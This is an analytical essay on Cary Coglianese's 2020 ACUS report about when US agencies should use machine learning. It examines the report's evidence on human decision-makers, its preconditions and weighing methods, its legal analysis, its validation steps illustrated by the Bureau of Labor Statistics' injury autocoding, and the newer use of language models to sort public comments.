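# Cary Coglianese's report "A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning"

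## What the report is and the comparison it asks agencies to make

*A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* is a 75-page report that aims to help public officials decide when machine learning should assist a human decision-maker and when it should replace one. Machine learning software finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or classify, without people specifying the form of the model. By 2020, federal agencies were already using it to forecast severe weather, read handwriting on mail and identify likely securities fraud. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and director of its Penn Program on Regulation, wrote the report that year for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure and gives other agencies non-binding advice.

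ACUS has a permanent staff but relies on members from other agencies and from outside government, mostly academics. Coglianese said in *Algorithm versus Algorithm* (2021), a seminar talk at the Harvard Kennedy School, that he was one of the outside members and chaired the rulemaking committee. The report was a project of ACUS's Office of the Chairman. ACUS describes its aim as weighing the strengths and weaknesses of human decision-making against those of artificial intelligence, to find areas where agencies should explore using AI. Coglianese's draft is dated 19 October 2020, and ACUS dates the final version 8 December 2020. In an author's note, Coglianese presents the views as his own and not necessarily those of ACUS, which adopted a separate official statement, Statement #20, the same month. He also credits Alicia Lai, a Penn student who later worked with him on an academic version, with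 major contributions to Parts I and II.

Most of the report argues that officials should consider whether to use machine learning. Part I lists the failings of human decision-makers. Part II explains machine learning, its advantages and the worries about it, and Part III reviews the law and finds no general bar to agencies using it. The framework comes only in Part IV and takes up about thirteen pages.

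### Machine learning as Coglianese explains it

Coglianese defines an algorithm as a set of clear steps for solving a problem, such as a recipe. In traditional statistical work, an analyst decides beforehand which variables to use. A machine-learning algorithm works out much of this itself from training data, a large set of past cases. In supervised learning, each past case has a label. For example, the software might receive thousands of pictures labeled "dog" or "cat", adjust its model until its predictions fit the labels well, and then sort unlabeled pictures. In unsupervised learning, the software finds groupings in the data without labels.

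The algorithm optimizes a mathematically stated goal, called the objective function, which defines a good fit. For a system that determines eligibility for benefits, the goal could be to minimize error in forecasting who qualifies. People still choose this goal, the type of algorithm and the data, and they tune the process, but they do not write the rule that connects an applicant's details to the result.

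The results of machine learning are hard to explain. In deep learning, the most intricate kind, data pass through many layers of linked units, and training changes the weights on the links until the predictions improve. The finished model may predict very well without containing any reason that an official could give a rejected applicant. Coglianese calls it "virtually impossible" for people to decipher how an algorithm arrived at its model. He is less absolute some twenty pages later, where he lists techniques that provide partial explanations. One is to shuffle the values of a single variable across all the cases and measure how much worse the predictions get, which shows how heavily the model relies on that variable.

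An algorithm can predict an outcome accurately without identifying its cause. A city could use one to predict where a water pipe is leaking from satellite photographs, sensor readings and residents' complaint calls. The calls would help locate the leak, but they would not explain why the pipe failed. This limits the algorithm's usefulness to agencies, because an official who wants to regulate one thing to reduce another needs evidence that the first causes the second, and the algorithm's output does not provide it.

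### Human algorithms and digital ones

Coglianese argues that government today is already complex, inscrutable, prone to bias and hard to hold to account, which are the objections critics raise to its use of machine learning. The law sets procedures that officials must follow to reach a valid decision, and officials use their own mental routines to reach it. He calls both the procedures and the routines algorithms, and argues that they can be at least as opaque and open to abuse as digital algorithms.

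Part I describes five physical limits on human decision-making, ten biases and several ways in which groups go wrong. Working memory, for example, holds about four variables at once, and tired surgeons make more mistakes. In an experiment by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues, Danish politicians could pick the better-performing of two schools when the schools were labeled "A" and "B", but did much worse when the labels revealed which school was private, a contentious matter in Danish politics. Committees suppress dissent for the sake of agreement. Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, courtrooms and psychology laboratories, and little comes from agencies' routine work. Coglianese reasonably assumes that civil servants have the same limits and biases as other people.

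Because the existing process is flawed, Coglianese argues that an agency has to ask whether that process or the proposed system does the task better. The fact that the proposed system would also make mistakes does not settle the question. He also writes that it is surely easier to retrain one algorithm than two million federal employees. An auditor can feed a program test cases and observe the results, whereas people rationalize their choices and often do not know why they made them.

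Calling human judgment an "algorithm" helps the report's case by making the replacement of a person with a program seem like a smaller change than it is. If an algorithm is a set of clear steps, a judgment that nobody can reconstruct is a poor example of one. A person who hears a claim can also notice that the case is unlike any other and say so. But the argument doesn't depend on the label. Anyone proposing a new procedure ought to compare it with the one it would replace, and critics who compare automation with an ideal official are making a mistake. How much the human process could be improved is then a factual question, and two of Coglianese's most striking examples deserve a closer look.

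### The disability judges

The first concerns Social Security. People whose claims for disability benefits fail can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides cases independently. The figures come from *Social Security Awards Depend More on Judge than Facts* (2011) by TRAC, a research group at Syracuse University that obtains and analyzes government records. TRAC calculated the share of claims granted by each judge who had decided at least 100 cases between October 2009 and March 2011, and compared judges only with others in the same office. The law requires offices to assign cases in rotation as far as possible, so judges in the same office should receive a similar mix of cases. If they apply similar standards, their grant rates should be close.

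In the Dallas (North) office, the share of claims each of the 15 judges granted ranged from 7.4% to 90.5%. Three judges granted 30% or fewer, and three granted 70% or more.

Coglianese offers this as a stark illustration but doesn't mention that Dallas (North) had the widest gap of the 155 offices TRAC ranked, at 83 points. In the office in the middle of the ranking, Alexandria, Louisiana, rates ranged from 28.1% to 70.3%, a gap of 42 points. That is still large enough to trouble anyone waiting for a hearing there, and it is a fairer illustration than the Dallas gap.

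He also notes in a footnote that the agency sharply disputed parts of the study, but he doesn't describe the dispute. In its *Statement on Second Flawed Report from Syracuse University* (2011), the Social Security Administration argued that variation is predictable because Congress gave the judges substantial independence. It also argued that a wider range does not prove that decisions had become more variable, because the number of judges had risen by 30%, and more judges by itself means more outliers at both ends. The agency further objected that TRAC had compared judges at the National Hearing Centers, who hear cases by video from all over the country, with judges in ordinary offices, and that the study had not been thoroughly peer reviewed. TRAC (2011) replied a week later that the agency had ignored the body of the study's evidence.

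The objection about outliers is a good one against TRAC's claim that disparities had grown since 2005–2006. It is much weaker against TRAC's findings about disparities at a single point in time, because TRAC had also excluded the highest and lowest quarter of judges in each office and measured the spread among the rest. In the typical office, the middle half still differed by 17.8 points. The complaint about video hearings does not apply to an ordinary office such as Dallas (North). Judicial independence explains the variation and perhaps excuses it, but it does not help a claimant whose result depends on which judge is assigned the case.

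Better evidence for Coglianese's premise already existed when he wrote. For *Social Security Disability* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed about 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015. It used a statistical model to hold constant the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office, whether the claimant had a lawyer or other representative, and many other factors. For a claim that was average on these factors, a generous judge (at the 95th percentile) would allow benefits 88% of the time and a strict one (at the 5th percentile) 42% of the time. The data did not include the severity of impairments, which could explain some differences between cases. But because cases were randomly assigned, it is unlikely that the strict judges received claims with milder impairments. Agency officials told GAO that the spread did not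 surprise them, given how complex the appeals are and how much discretion judges have.

Appeals to the courts may not reduce the inconsistency in these disability decisions. Krent and Morris found the same kind of inconsistency among the federal judges who review them.

So the disability evidence holds, but in a more moderate form than the Dallas figures suggest. It cannot show which judges are right. GAO said explicitly that it had made no finding on whether any decision was correct. A gap of 46 points could mean that the strict judges are refusing many deserving people, that the generous ones are paying many who do not qualify, or some of each.

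### The parole judges

Coglianese's second piece of evidence, a study he cites to show how fatigue affects judgment, has held up less well than the first. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published it in 2011 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking*, they examined more than 1,000 parole rulings that eight experienced Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time just after a food break. The rate fell during the session, sometimes to zero, and returned to 65% after the next break. Coglianese called the pattern well documented in his Harvard talk.

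The pattern is in the data, but its cause is much less certain because the researchers recorded rulings and breaks without measuring how tired or hungry anyone was. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same journal, also in 2011, that the order of cases was not random. They reported that the parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last within each batch. Those prisoners win parole less often at any time of day. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

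Andreas Glöckner raised a different difficulty in 2016, in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Favorable rulings took longer than unfavorable ones, so even a judge who never tires, but would rather not start a long case just before lunch, will stop early when the next file looks long and carry on when it looks short. The last cases before a break will then be mostly quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this habit could produce a drop of similar size. The judges did choose when to stop, and National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that the number of cases in a session varied with when the judge called the break. Later research that used an arbitrary order of appearance found a similar but weaker decline. Sitting too long may well have some effect, but hunger probably does not explain a fall from 65% to nothing, and an agency should not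 base a case for automation on that claim.

### What the evidence can support

Coglianese's comparison holds without the parole study, though that study is his most vivid example. The disability figures are enough to show that one large federal program treats similar claims very differently depending on who hears them. At the start of Part II, he writes that recognizing human limits does not automatically mean a machine-learning system will do better, only that there is room for improvement. He is also cautious about the evidence in favor of machines, citing a review by Myura Nagendran and colleagues of studies in which software appeared to outperform doctors at reading medical images. Many of those studies had weak methods, and not all the systems had been tested in real-world conditions.

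In a case like disability hearings, room for improvement doesn't mean that machine learning would improve the decisions. A single program would treat identical files identically, which no group of 1,500 judges will ever do, but its decisions could be consistent and still wrong, as they would be if it denied every claim. If it were trained on the judges' own past rulings, it would learn from people who disagree with one another and pick up whatever prejudice their rulings contain. Coglianese cites studies suggesting that some Black applicants fare worse than white ones. Having only one algorithm to retrain is an advantage, but a flaw in it would affect every claimant in the country, while one judge's bad habits affect only that judge's cases.

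The choice between human and digital algorithms tends to hide a third option, which is to have the same officials work under better arrangements. Coglianese mentions the World Health Organization's one-page surgical checklist, which significantly reduced deaths and complications without software. In the disability program, GAO estimated that the gap between strict and generous judges narrowed from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, which officials attributed partly to training and new reviews of judges' decisions. That progress was slow, and GAO could not determine whether the change was statistically significant. Still, an agency that compares a new system only with its current hearings, and never with hearings it has tried to improve, is holding the software to a low standard.

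## Deciding whether machine learning suits a government task

An agency that accepts the comparison still has to make it for a particular task. Coglianese says officials should first ask whether machine learning could do the task at all. His 2020 report is about "narrow" AI, systems that each work on one well-defined problem set by people. He gives three preconditions for using them. A task need not meet them perfectly, but if it doesn't meet them even minimally, he says the agency should stop considering machine learning for it.

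### The preconditions

The agency first needs a goal precise enough to serve as an objective function, such as minimizing errors about who qualifies for a benefit. If it also wants to avoid unfairness to applicants from a racial minority, it has to define fairness. It could match awards to each group's share of the population or of the applicants, or it could try to refuse qualified people at the same rate in every group. It also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in fairness, and the statute may offer no guidance. Human officials rarely have to be this explicit. They can agree to be "reasonable" while disagreeing about what that requires, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

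A goal can be precise and still be wrong. Federal regulators once judged packages for drugs and household chemicals by how well they kept children from opening them. Adults struggled to open the packages too, and many left them open afterward. The regulators then redefined their objective. Coglianese discusses this case under the heading of clarity, but the original goal was already clear. It didn't account for how adults would behave, which the regulators learned only from experience.

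The agency also needs plenty of data on repeated cases. Its records may exist only on paper, or in separate databases with no common identifier to link them. Some cases are also too different to compare. Coglianese expects data to be easier to find for deciding from X-rays whether a miner qualifies for black lung benefits than for deciding whether an asylum applicant has a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The asylum standard requires a fear that is both genuine and objectively reasonable, and very different circumstances can meet it.

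Asylum claims are not rare, so a shortage of cases can't fully explain why they are hard to handle with machine learning. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, a later version of the framework, Coglianese and Lai (2022) better describe the requirement as repeated events for which an agency can collect a common set of variables. Asylum files also lack a reliable record of which decisions were right for an algorithm to learn from, since officials seldom find out what happened to the people they turned away.

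The last precondition is external validity, which means that results from the training data must hold for the people and conditions where the system is used. Coglianese mostly worries about change over time. An economic forecasting algorithm might fail in a recession caused by a pandemic, because nothing in its data resembles one. Moving a system to a new place can do as much damage. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for judging the risk of releasing defendants before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong there, so courts detain too many people.

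Human judgment also fails in unfamiliar conditions, so Coglianese and Lai ask only that a system have more external validity than the human alternative. They add a fourth precondition, adequate resources, which covers money, expertise, computing and cybersecurity. The 2020 report discusses most of these needs but leaves them off its numbered list.

### Three ways of weighing the options

If the task passes, the agency needs a way to decide which process is better overall. Lawyers might turn to the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits had stopped without a prior hearing. The test weighs the private interest at stake, the errors that a procedure would prevent, and the cost to the government. When an agency compares a machine with people doing the same task, the private stake is the same on both sides. Roughly, the machine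 wins if:

stake × (machine accuracy − human accuracy) > machine cost − human cost

A machine that replaces hundreds of officials will probably cost less, which makes the right-hand side of the formula negative, so any gain in accuracy is enough for the machine to pass the test. Coglianese concludes that the test often comes down to which process is more accurate, but under the formula a slightly less accurate machine also passes if it saves enough money. In his Harvard talk, Coglianese (2021) described the test as practically made for machine learning. He considers this a weakness of the test as a guide to policy, and adds that the test takes too little account of effects on the rest of society.

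Benefit-cost analysis is a broader test that, in its strict form, puts a monetary value on every consequence and picks the option with the largest net benefit. Coglianese accepts this in principle but doubts that agencies could do it. For example, a system might be cheaper and more accurate overall but make more mistakes about members of a racial group that has long suffered discrimination. He thinks it may not be meaningful or justifiable to put a monetary value on that harm and weigh it against the savings.

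Coglianese prefers multi-factor analysis, in which an official lists the criteria that matter, rates the human process and the proposed system on each one as "+", "+/-" or "-", and puts the ratings in a table. An agency can do this before it pays for development, again before deployment, and later when it evaluates the system in use.

This is the most practical of the three methods, but officials must judge for themselves how many minuses in the table a plus is worth, which is the hardest step. In his talk, Coglianese urged agencies to think about the weights but didn't propose any. It is a little odd that officials can leave their trade-offs unstated when deciding whether to adopt an algorithm, since the people who build it have to state theirs in numbers. Coglianese and Lai drop the discussion of the three methods, though they still tell officials to be specific about the size of each gain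 or loss and to decide which matter most.

### Which outcomes count

Coglianese sorts the criteria into three groups. The first covers whether the system would serve the agency's own goals by being more accurate, faster, cheaper and more consistent. The second covers effects on the people the agency deals with directly, including whether some of them suffer disproportionately and whether they feel well served. A chatbot may be a poor substitute for a helpful official and still be better than hours on hold. The third covers effects on the wider public, which are more serious for some tasks than others. An error in licensing commercial pilots endangers passengers who had no part in the licensing process, while a sorting error at the post office delays a letter.

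Coglianese's evidence that automation can satisfy the people it serves comes from eBay, whose software settles most disputes without human help. Customers who have had disputes are reportedly more inclined to return than those who never had one. This is weak evidence for the software, because frequent buyers are likely to have more disputes and return more often anyway. eBay's customers can also shop elsewhere, whereas a person claiming disability benefits can't take the claim to another agency.

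The groups help an official notice considerations that a narrow list would miss, but they don't rank them. Coglianese would let the Postal Service accept a few more sorting errors in return for dramatically lower costs, but he wouldn't make the same trade in a system that looks for safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

### Legal and political risk

Coglianese argues that algorithms would easily satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, one of two constitutional doctrines that might seem to require a human decision-maker. The doctrine bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. Courts have accepted principles as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity", while an algorithm can't run without a mathematically exact objective.

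That argument has a gap, because Congress has to supply the principle but the agency writes the objective function. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can save an unlawfully broad statute by adopting its own limits, so an exact algorithm doesn't fix a vague law. The conclusion still holds because courts have rarely found a law too vague. Coglianese and Lai concede that the Supreme Court may revive the doctrine but doubt that it will become a major constraint.

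A stricter version of the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to delegate government decisions to private parties, who may act in their own interest. Coglianese replies that an algorithm has no interests and optimizes for whatever objective its operators specify. This argument is convincing if public officials choose the objective, but less so if a contractor makes the important choices for them.

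The second doctrine is due process, where the *Mathews* test applies again, this time as law. Coglianese thinks a system that reduces errors and costs will satisfy it, and that due process might one day even require agencies to use algorithms. People also expect a decision-maker who will listen to them, and he suggests that agencies could meet part of that expectation earlier, by opening the system's design to public comment and expert review. A system that passes *Mathews* is probably lawful if it works as promised, but Coglianese can't treat passing as much of a recommendation, because he rejected the test as a policy guide for favoring machines.

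An agency can win in court and still spend years there, so Coglianese also considers the risk of lawsuits and public controversy. It depends on how much is at stake and on the role of the algorithm's result. The result may be an input, which an official considers among other factors, a default that a person can override, or the final decision. He puts these into a grid colored like a traffic signal, from green for the least litigation risk to red for the greatest. His explanations of it give the following picture:

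| | Input | Default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Least risk | Reading handwriting on mail: no meaningful risk | Chatbot that resets staff passwords: no litigation risk |
| **High stakes** | Risk score that a judge considers in sentencing: risk may be modest | Harder to defend than an input | Greatest risk |

The sentencing example comes from *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the use of such a score partly because the score did not determine the sentence.

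The grid measures risk to the agency rather than to the public. High stakes make a lawsuit more likely, but they also make mistakes more harmful, and Coglianese argues that this can be a reason to automate if the system is much more accurate or consistent than officials. He also said in his talk that agencies sometimes give too much weight to risks to themselves. The stakes are also not always obvious in advance. Boston's attempt to redesign its school bus schedules, one of his examples, led to a public backlash. In the later version, Coglianese and Lai replace the grid with a section called "Justifying the Use", where they keep the same two factors but discuss how to prepare for controversy by building a public case.

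### An invented example

Imagine a benefits agency with a seven-month backlog. Intake officers skim new claims and pull out those that look certain to succeed, so that an examiner can approve them early. A proposed tool would do the skimming instead. It would estimate the probability that the agency will eventually approve each claim and send the top tenth to the examiner. The goal is precise, the agency has years of past claims with known results, and it can retrain the tool when the rules change. The tool's result is an input, because the examiner still decides. The agency's ratings, also invented, are these:

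| Criterion | Group | Intake officers | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on clear claims | Agency goals | - | + |
| Staff cost | Agency goals | - | + |
| Consistency | Agency goals | - | + |
| Treatment of claimants with thin medical records | People affected | +/- | - |
| Ability to explain why a claim was passed over | People affected | + | - |
| Money paid in error | Wider public | +/- | +/- |

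Coglianese rates the options only with symbols, but converting these to numbers shows how much the choice depends on priorities. If "+" counts as 1, "+/-" as 0 and "-" as −1, then with equal weights the officers score −2 and the tool scores 1, so the agency should buy the tool. If the two criteria about claimants count double, both options score −1. If they count triple, the officers score higher, with 0 against the tool's −3.

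An agency can also use the table to find a better design. If it reserved some early reviews for people with thin medical records, the tool's rating on that criterion might rise to "+/-". The two options would then tie only when the claimant criteria counted triple, so an agency that counts them double should now buy the tool. However, the arithmetic treats every plus as equal, even though a plus for speed could mean saving two days or five months.

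### When an accurate prediction is not enough

The most serious objection to this way of choosing is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Wang and colleagues raise it against what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and the prediction is used to decide how to treat that person. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight closely, including tools for pretrial release, child-welfare investigations and hiring. In their 2023 draft, they call the whole category "presumptively illegitimate" and put the burden on developers to show that a tool is not harmful. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write instead that these concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms".

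Two of their seven objections bear directly on the framework. The first is that predicting an outcome is not enough to know what an intervention will do. A model may correctly identify a student as likely to drop out, but if the student is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't help. The second is that the decision can change the outcome. A court that sets a high bail because it predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely.

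The other objection is that the model predicts something measurable instead of what the agency cares about. Courts want to know about future crimes, but the data record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Wang and colleagues also cite ImpactPro, a commercial tool for choosing patients who need extra care, which predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Costs are a poor measure of need when some people have less access to care.

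Coglianese appears to cite the same case for the opposite purpose, to support his point that algorithms are easier to retrain than people. He notes that after researchers found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm, they quickly built a prototype that corrected it. Both readings are fair. The repair was quick once somebody had noticed the problem, but the tool would have passed the first two preconditions because it had a precise goal and plenty of data, even though the goal was the wrong one.

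The main opposing view comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that many policy problems need only a prediction. Their example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which takes only a forecast because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real case in which someone could choose the best intervention without studying causes. Later work compares the value of prediction with that of other ways of helping. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) gives a formal way to compare better predictions with other changes, and treats resource limits as something the designer can adjust. An agency might do more good by helping more people than by ranking them better. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals works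 better than choosing whole units, such as neighborhoods, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

Results from real systems are mixed, which counts against a blanket verdict for or against machine learning. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe several of these results in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, whose many co-authors include all four critics of predictive optimization. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for warning schools about likely dropouts suggested little or no effect. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended programs for jobseekers. Liu and colleagues want agencies to judge a system by its effect on people's lives and to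 compare it with the alternative, which may be simple priority rules or an official's discretion.

That is close to Coglianese's own comparison, and his second group of outcomes could include it. The objection also doesn't apply to many of the uses he discusses. Wang and colleagues exclude software that applies existing eligibility rules and models that imitate past human judgments. The hypothetical ranking tool is mostly of the second kind, because it predicts the agency's own approvals. If a miner has black lung disease and the law grants benefits for it, the agency doesn't need to ask whether payment will change the miner's future. But where an agency acts to change what someone will do or suffer, as in pretrial release or child welfare, accuracy shouldn't be the main test, and the agency needs evidence that acting on the predictions helps.

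### Language models and public comments

General-purpose language models create a different problem for the framework. The developer has already trained the model on a vast amount of text, so an official can use it by describing the task in ordinary words, without writing an objective function or supplying training data. In 2022, Coglianese and Lai still held that a task without large quantities of relevant data was not a candidate for machine learning.

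Sorting public comments is a good test because agencies now use these models for it. An agency that proposes a rule must usually invite and consider comments. The Federal Communications Commission received 22 million on its net neutrality rule and used an earlier AI tool to sort them. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own, to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

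The goal must still be clear, even though it is now stated in words instead of mathematics. Someone has to decide how to classify a comment from a hospital that likes a rule but calls its deadline impossible. If nobody does, the model will classify it anyway. The packaging mistake is also easy to repeat here, because support and opposition are simple to count, while the agency's legal duty is to respond to the significant points people raise. One engineer's letter about a faulty calculation can matter more than 10,000 copies of a form letter, but a sentiment score would record it as a single "oppose".

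The data requirement has changed the most. The agency no longer needs thousands of labeled comments to train a model, but it needs a sample sorted by its own staff to measure how often the model is wrong. The requirement for external validity has not changed. A model that handles short complaints about airline fees may misread a technical submission on vaccine storage, so a good result on one rule doesn't show that the model will work on the next. The supplier may also update the model before the agency uses it on the next rule.

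The same change weakens the contrast between black lung and asylum. A language model can read an asylum applicant's story, however unusual, and apply a standard written in words, so a lack of similar past cases no longer rules out automation. But there is still no reliable answer to check the result against. In 2020 that would have stopped an agency from building a system at all, whereas now the agency can have one running within days without knowing whether its decisions are right.

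Comment sorting is an input on Coglianese's grid, which should make it fairly safe even when the rule itself is important. But the former federal officials in Lee's report warn that courts may overturn rules made with these tools, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decisions and people generally can't trace how the models reach their conclusions. The risk depends on how officials use the sorted comments. If they read only those marked "substantive", the sorting determines what the agency considers, even though it is classed as an input, and officials will never see an important objection that was mislabeled.

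## Testing, auditing, buying and disclosing a system

When an official rates a proposed system "+" for accuracy, the rating is a forecast until somebody tests it. Coglianese calls this testing validation and describes four steps. The agency tests the algorithm on historic data, and it may then run the system alongside its officials temporarily to see how it works in practice. After switching to the new system, the agency evaluates it early, while it still employs people who know how to do the job. Later, it checks that each upgrade improves on the previous version, or at least has no unacceptable side effects.

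Coglianese doesn't say how large the tests should be, where the correct answers come from or what result should stop a project. One of his examples is more useful on these points than the paragraph.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics tests its injury coding

Each year the Bureau's Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) collects more than 200,000 short accounts of people getting hurt at work. One might describe a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet floor while mopping a gym and broke an arm. The Bureau assigns each account codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the object that caused the harm, and any secondary object. Staff once assigned all of these codes by hand.

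Coglianese reports that the Bureau's system, in use since 2014, assigns 81% of the codes without a person and is more accurate on average than a trained human coder. The 81% matches the average share for the five main codes in 2018.

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes the separate test that provides the evidence on accuracy. The Bureau took 1,000 past cases, hid the original codes and had three experts in different regions code each case independently. Reviewers in the national office settled the disagreements. The Bureau then scored both the software and its old manual process against these answers. The manual process had the right occupation in 68.3% of cases and the right event in 52.4%, while a new neural network scored 78.6% and 69.8%. Across all six codes, the network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

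Coglianese wants this kind of comparison with the human status quo, and the Bureau made it fairly by including the reviews and automatic checks that followed manual coding. The correct answers were still partly a matter of judgment, since a job such as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes. When the Bureau had regional experts code a sample of 1,000 cases, pairs of experts agreed only 70.4% of the time on average.

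The Bureau also introduced the software slowly. According to David Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, the Bureau first used it only for review. In 2014 it let the software assign 26% of occupation codes and no codes of any other type. According to Alexander Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the model attaches a probability to each code it proposes, and a person takes over when that probability is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the Bureau tried different values and compared the resulting mix of human and machine codes with the experts' answers. It also holds back a sample of new cases to keep reassessing the model.

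The share of codes that the software assigns has risen and fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives figures for six codes, which average 85% in 2019, 66% in 2020, 92% in 2022 and 81% in 2023, the latest year. The Bureau gives no reason for either fall. The pandemic may explain the first, since it brought cases unlike those in the training data. The second probably reflects a new classification of injuries that the Bureau adopted for cases from 2023 onward. The automatic share for the nature of the injury dropped from 95% to 72% that year, while the share for occupation, which has its own classification, rose. Measure had warned in 2017 that the Bureau might have to return to manual coding after adopting new classifications, until it had enough fresh data.

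These falls are a good argument for Coglianese's third step. The work left to people more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, from 15% of codes to 34%. If the Bureau had laid off its coders after the good results of 2019, it would have had too few people to do this work. The fourth step looks less complete. In 2021 the Bureau rebuilt the system around an open-source language model, and three years later Oh still listed measuring the biases inherited from that model as future work.

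Coglianese's other striking figure has had much less testing. He writes that algorithms can reduce jailing rates by 41.9% without an increase in crime, but he doesn't mention that the figure comes from a simulation. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues produced it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 working paper that used court records from New York City. Those records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly addressed this problem by using the differences between strict and lenient judges with similar cases. They started with the people a lenient judge had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. The work is careful, but it belongs to the first of the four steps and doesn't show whether judges would follow the algorithm's advice.

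### What an accuracy score can hide

Suppose a benefits agency tests a model on 10,000 claims, of which 4,000 are eligible. The numbers are invented.

| | Officials | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials in group A (3,000 eligible) | 450 (15%) | 300 (10%) |
| Wrongful denials in group B (1,000 eligible) | 150 (15%) | 200 (20%) |
| Wrongful grants (6,000 ineligible) | 600 (10%) | 300 (5%) |
| All errors | 1,200 | 800 |
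| Accuracy | 88% | 92% |

The model is more accurate, cheaper for the taxpayer and better for most eligible people. It is worse for eligible people in group B, who used to face the same risk of a wrongful denial as everyone else and now face twice the risk that group A does. The accuracy score doesn't show this because the 50 extra wrongful denials in group B are only 0.5% of all claims, and the model avoids 450 errors elsewhere. The total number of wrongful denials doesn't show it either, since it falls from 600 to 500. The agency has to calculate the rate of wrongful denials for each group.

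All of this assumes that the agency knows which claims are eligible. Its files record what officials decided. If the agency used those decisions as the correct answers, officials would score 100% by definition, and the model would be marked wrong each time it corrected one of their mistakes. In this example, the model's score could be anywhere from 80%, if it and the officials never erred on the same claim, to 95%, if their errors overlapped as much as the figures allow. A model that copied every decision, including the mistakes, would score 100% while being 88% accurate.

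The Bureau's method solves this problem by having several experts decide a sample of cases afresh without seeing the earlier result. If the agency runs the model alongside its officials, as Coglianese suggests, the experts can save time by reviewing only the claims on which the model and the officials disagree. This shows which is more accurate, overall and in each group, because errors that both make cancel out in the comparison. It won't reveal those shared errors, and there could be as many as 750 of them here.

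An agency that wants to know how a system treats a small group also has to sample that group more heavily. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include about 100 eligible people from group B. Officials would have wrongly denied about 15 of them and the model about 20, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Audits and equal protection

Coglianese argues that it is easier to check one program for bias and retrain it than to do the same for a whole workforce. Researchers studying discrimination in hiring had to invent résumés and spend months approaching employers to collect data, whereas auditing an algorithm requires only the system and some input data. He adds that bias training for people has a modest effect at best.

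He is right about access to the decision-maker, but an audit requires more than that. The simplest audit changes the claimant's race in a file and checks whether the result changes. The invented model could pass this test and still treat group B worse, for instance because people in that group have thinner medical records. Finding this problem requires the correct answers and each claimant's group, which the agency may never have collected. When ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, it gathered scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labeled higher risk, which it could not have learned from the scores alone because they don't show which labels were wrong.

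A claimant who suspects bias might also sue under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, but Coglianese expects few such suits to succeed. Courts look for intentional discrimination, and a program that optimizes a neutral goal, such as correct eligibility decisions, offers little evidence of intent. Courts have also objected to treating a whole group alike, which an algorithm is unlikely to do. Even if a court applied stricter review, the government could argue that the system serves a compelling interest. The wrongly denied people in group B would therefore probably lose, because nobody set out to harm them and most eligible people in their group still receive benefits.

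The conclusion is sound for a model like this one, though parts of the argument are not. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court required proof of intent in a case against an Illinois village, but a footnote in the 2020 report suggests that state officials can violate equal protection without intent. If an agency gives its model race as a variable, the list of variables proves that the model classifies by group, yet Coglianese writes that such classification "will likely never be provable with algorithms". Such proof matters more since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. An agency that tried to correct a biased model by adding race to its inputs would now be taking a serious legal risk.

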